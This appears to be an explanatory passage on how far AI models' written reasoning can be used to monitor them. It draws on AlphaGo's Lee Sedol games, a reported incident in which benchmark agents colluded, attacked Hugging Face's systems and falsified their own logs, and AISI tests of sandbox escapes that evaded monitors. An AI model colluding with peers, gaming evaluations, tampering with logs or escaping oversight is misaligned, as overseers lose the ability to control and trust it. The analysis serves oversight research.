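They also stopped GPT-OSS-120B at successive points in its reasoning on the science questions and sampled new endings, to test whether each added stretch of text changed the probability of the model's final answer. Before any retraining, only 41.9% of the chains of thought contained a stretch that clearly shifted this probability by more than 10 percentage points. In the rest, the text may have shifted the probability in steps too small for the test to detect, or the model may have settled on its answer before it started writing. By contrast,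 every simulation in a log of AlphaZero's search counts towards the choice of move.

Retraining raised the figure to at most 45.5%, an increase within the margin of error. For the model that had learned to reason briefly, the figure rose from 37.4% to at most 41.9%, again with overlapping margins. The evidence that monitors can predict more after retraining is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the model relies more on its written reasoning.

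The earlier paper *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) showed that shared information between reasoning and output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the monitor must also be able to extract it. For example, reasoning written in a language the monitor doesn't know would contain the information but be useless for monitoring.

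Anwar and colleagues don't yet know how well the gains will persist after further training, or in models that get better at reasoning silently. The method also has to score each output against every other piece of reasoning for the same prompt, which is practical for single answers but requires increasing amounts of compute for agents that take many steps.

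## Case records from matches and deployed models

Researchers who test written reasoning usually know the right answer in advance because they planted the hint or built the impossible task. People investigating a surprising decision in a match or a deployment have to work backwards from whatever record the system left.

### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. DeepMind's staff used the program's figures to explain one famous move and one damaging mistake.

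On the famous 37th move of game two, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play so early, and some commentators first took it for an error. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, later found that the policy network had given the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The network had learned from the games of human experts, so this figure was an estimate of how likely a human was to play there.

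A search is slow to try a move with a prior that low. If the knight sacrifice in the earlier chess example had a prior of 1 in 10,000, the search would first try it after about a million simulations. AlphaGo's search used different settings, so that number doesn't carry over exactly, but a move with such a low prior can collect the most visits only if the positions after it keep scoring well. DeepMind could therefore trace AlphaGo's choice to the search, which had overridden the policy network's low prior.

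Nobody could tell from the log why those positions scored well. In the 2016 program, each score combined the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. Professional players later explained how the stone worked with AlphaGo's other stones and gave the program influence over the centre. They may well be right about Go, but their explanations came from their own knowledge of the game, and AlphaGo's network may have relied on something else.

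In game four, Lee played a surprising move in the centre, move 78. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was a mistake, and that the value network's output was around 70% at the time and dropped only at about move 87. For about eight moves, counting both sides, anyone watching that number would have thought AlphaGo was winning comfortably, but it eventually resigned.

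DeepMind reported that the policy network had also given Lee's move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. That explains why AlphaGo hadn't prepared for the move, but not why it replied badly, because by move 79 Lee's stone was on the board and every simulation started from a position that included it. The published figures don't show whether the program misjudged the positions it reached or gave low priors to the later moves that would have exposed the problem.

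The log accurately recorded the network's estimates throughout, including the mistaken 70%. Silver has since called such errors delusions, because the program can misjudge a position for many moves in a row. KataGo's confidence during the ring attacks looks similar, although those attacks were found by training an attacker, while Lee found his move during a game.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model involved as an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release.

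OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

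The agents' reasoning was most useful for explaining their motive. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Many of them had already worked out the benchmark's answers by a forbidden route, and they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. A record of the agents' actions would not have revealed this mistaken belief, and someone who saw only the break-in might have assumed that they wanted to steal the answers.

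The investigators also learned that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they thought the group's research into cheating would be useful and they tended to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

In one respect, the written reasoning was more trustworthy than the record of actions. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the investigators found that an agent had made the log show something other than the command it ran. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"

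METR doesn't know why the agents made this assumption. It suggests they may have learned it in training, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, or from reading about the benchmark. If they learned it in training, a developer that started rewarding or punishing the reasoning text might lose the candid reasoning that made this investigation possible.

In the cases METR saw, whenever the agents wrote about tampering, they described it as a way to fool the automated scorer, never as a way to fool people. This is useful evidence about their aims, but it wouldn't reveal any aim that an agent didn't need to write down.

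### Gaps in the reconstruction

The investigators estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Resets of the agents' working environments had erased parts of many transcripts. All the falsified log entries they found were small, obvious tests. They couldn't rule out subtler ones, but if any agent had erased its tracks completely, they would have expected to see some attempts of intermediate skill. They never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, around the start of July 12.

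The investigators could not read a thousand transcripts of that length in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, but they made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one summarised a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

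GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but isn't confident it would have noticed a lie. A log of AlphaZero's search is also too long to check by hand, but using a program to count its visits creates no conflict of interest.

The investigators couldn't rerun the decisions either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and its own researchers couldn't use it. Wang and colleagues could rerun KataGo's search from the positions where it had gone wrong, but nobody could give one of these agents the same messages again with one sentence removed from its reasoning. The record therefore shows what the agents wrote before they joined the attack, but can't prove that those reasons made them join.

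The agreed scope excluded some questions, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI also limited the published version to 30 direct excerpts of reasoning, while the investigators' private report contained more than 100. METR says that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions.

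A readable record also helps stop an attack only if someone acts on it. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, point out that OpenAI missed several chances to notice the activity, including one in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. The recorded reasoning was far more useful for investigating the attack than for preventing it.

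### Few cases and no control group

AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played five games, and people study two of the moves because they were surprising. Nobody can replay game two with an ordinary 37th move to find out whether Lee would have lost anyway.

The Hugging Face investigation had far more data but a similar problem. Its main set of transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the message board, so it left out the tens of thousands that hadn't. METR thinks the benchmark contributed, because its makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task will look widely for ways to cheat. That is plausible, but measuring the effect would require comparing agents that had impossible tasks with otherwise similar agents that had solvable ones.

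Outsiders also see only the cases that companies discover and choose to share. Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail. An earlier METR report, from May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents at four companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Winter (2026) reports in *Suspicious Minds* that independent researchers only recently discovered that OpenAI agents had attacked another software service, RubyGems, in May. The true number of incidents is therefore probably higher than any published count.

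Investigators who depend on a company's cooperation also have a reason to be tactful. METR acknowledges that when it negotiated edits, it took into account that its findings might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, though it stands by its conclusions.

Collections of solved cases probably make written reasoning look more revealing than it is. An agent that writes "we can cheat the scorer" is easier to catch than one that reaches the same decision silently, and its case is easier to reconstruct afterwards, so these collections will contain too many agents that wrote down their reasoning.

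### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, less than a week after METR published its findings, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model used recurrent depth, which lets a model do more computation before it has to write anything. Several researchers thought this threatened the kind of evidence that had just proved useful.

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the Hugging Face investigation, reacted most strongly, saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the technique was "potentially reckless" and noted that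 reading the models' reasoning had been one of the few ways to piece together the July attack.

Much of the objection was about precedent. Several of the experts Kahn cites feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. They weren't worried that Astra itself would be hard to monitor. Hashim reports a related view, that a company should never give up any monitorability for performance, because even a small step weakens the norm against doing so.

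Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4 came out in 2023 and couldn't work through much in one pass, so if he is right, Astra would still have to write out long reasoning. In the same post, quoted at length in *Astra* (Reece, 2026), Pachocki also called chain-of-thought monitoring "fragile" and said that it was getting weaker for reasons that don't depend on a model's architecture. He added that strengthening it is a core goal of OpenAI's research.

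The factor of two is a relevant reply to the claim that Astra did all its reasoning in hidden loops. But OpenAI never published the depth of GPT-4, so outsiders can't turn the ratio into a number of steps or check it. The ratio also limits only the length of the hidden computation, and a better-trained network can do more with the same number of layers. A promise about one model doesn't remove the worry about precedent either, since a competitor could adopt the loops without the limit.

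Later evidence partly supports both sides. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon model is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI's choice of architecture for Astra can't have caused that. OpenAI's November study linked better silent reasoning both to lower perplexity and to some architectural changes. The critics were right that architecture matters, but avoiding loops wouldn't have stopped the decline in monitorability.

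Redwood Research has proposed replacing such assurances with verified reports, which companies would produce with outside evaluators, on how much hidden serial computation their models do. The reports would cover every general-purpose internal model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes. The evaluators could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements, so they wouldn't need to see the models' designs. The Hugging Face attack is a good argument for including prototypes, because a model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of it.

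### AISI's tests across models

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might deteriorate. AISI then tracked the relevant properties while testing new models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published on December 2, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

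The Chinese news site ifeng reported results from a test that used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can do without writing any working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and Astra differs from earlier models in many ways besides its architecture, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the loops.

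AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often models omit content unprompted.

Another experiment tested a monitor that saw only a model's actions. Researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of attempts, and a newer model, which AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer, did so in 32%.

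Those percentages exclude runs in which a model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the total. The lower figure is a better measure of how often this version would escape when told to, while the higher one better measures how well it can evade the monitor when it tries. Without the earlier models' refusal rates, it is hard to tell how much the overall risk has changed. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Harder plans seem to leave more evidence in a model's actions, much as they do in its written reasoning.

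Being observed can also change what a language model writes. In 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew about a monitor. AlphaGo's search would have produced the same log whether or not anyone at DeepMind planned to read it.

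OpenAI reported that the monitorability of Astra's reasoning had fallen significantly, and that its agents had tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. It is somewhat reassuring that the agents' reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and that METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.
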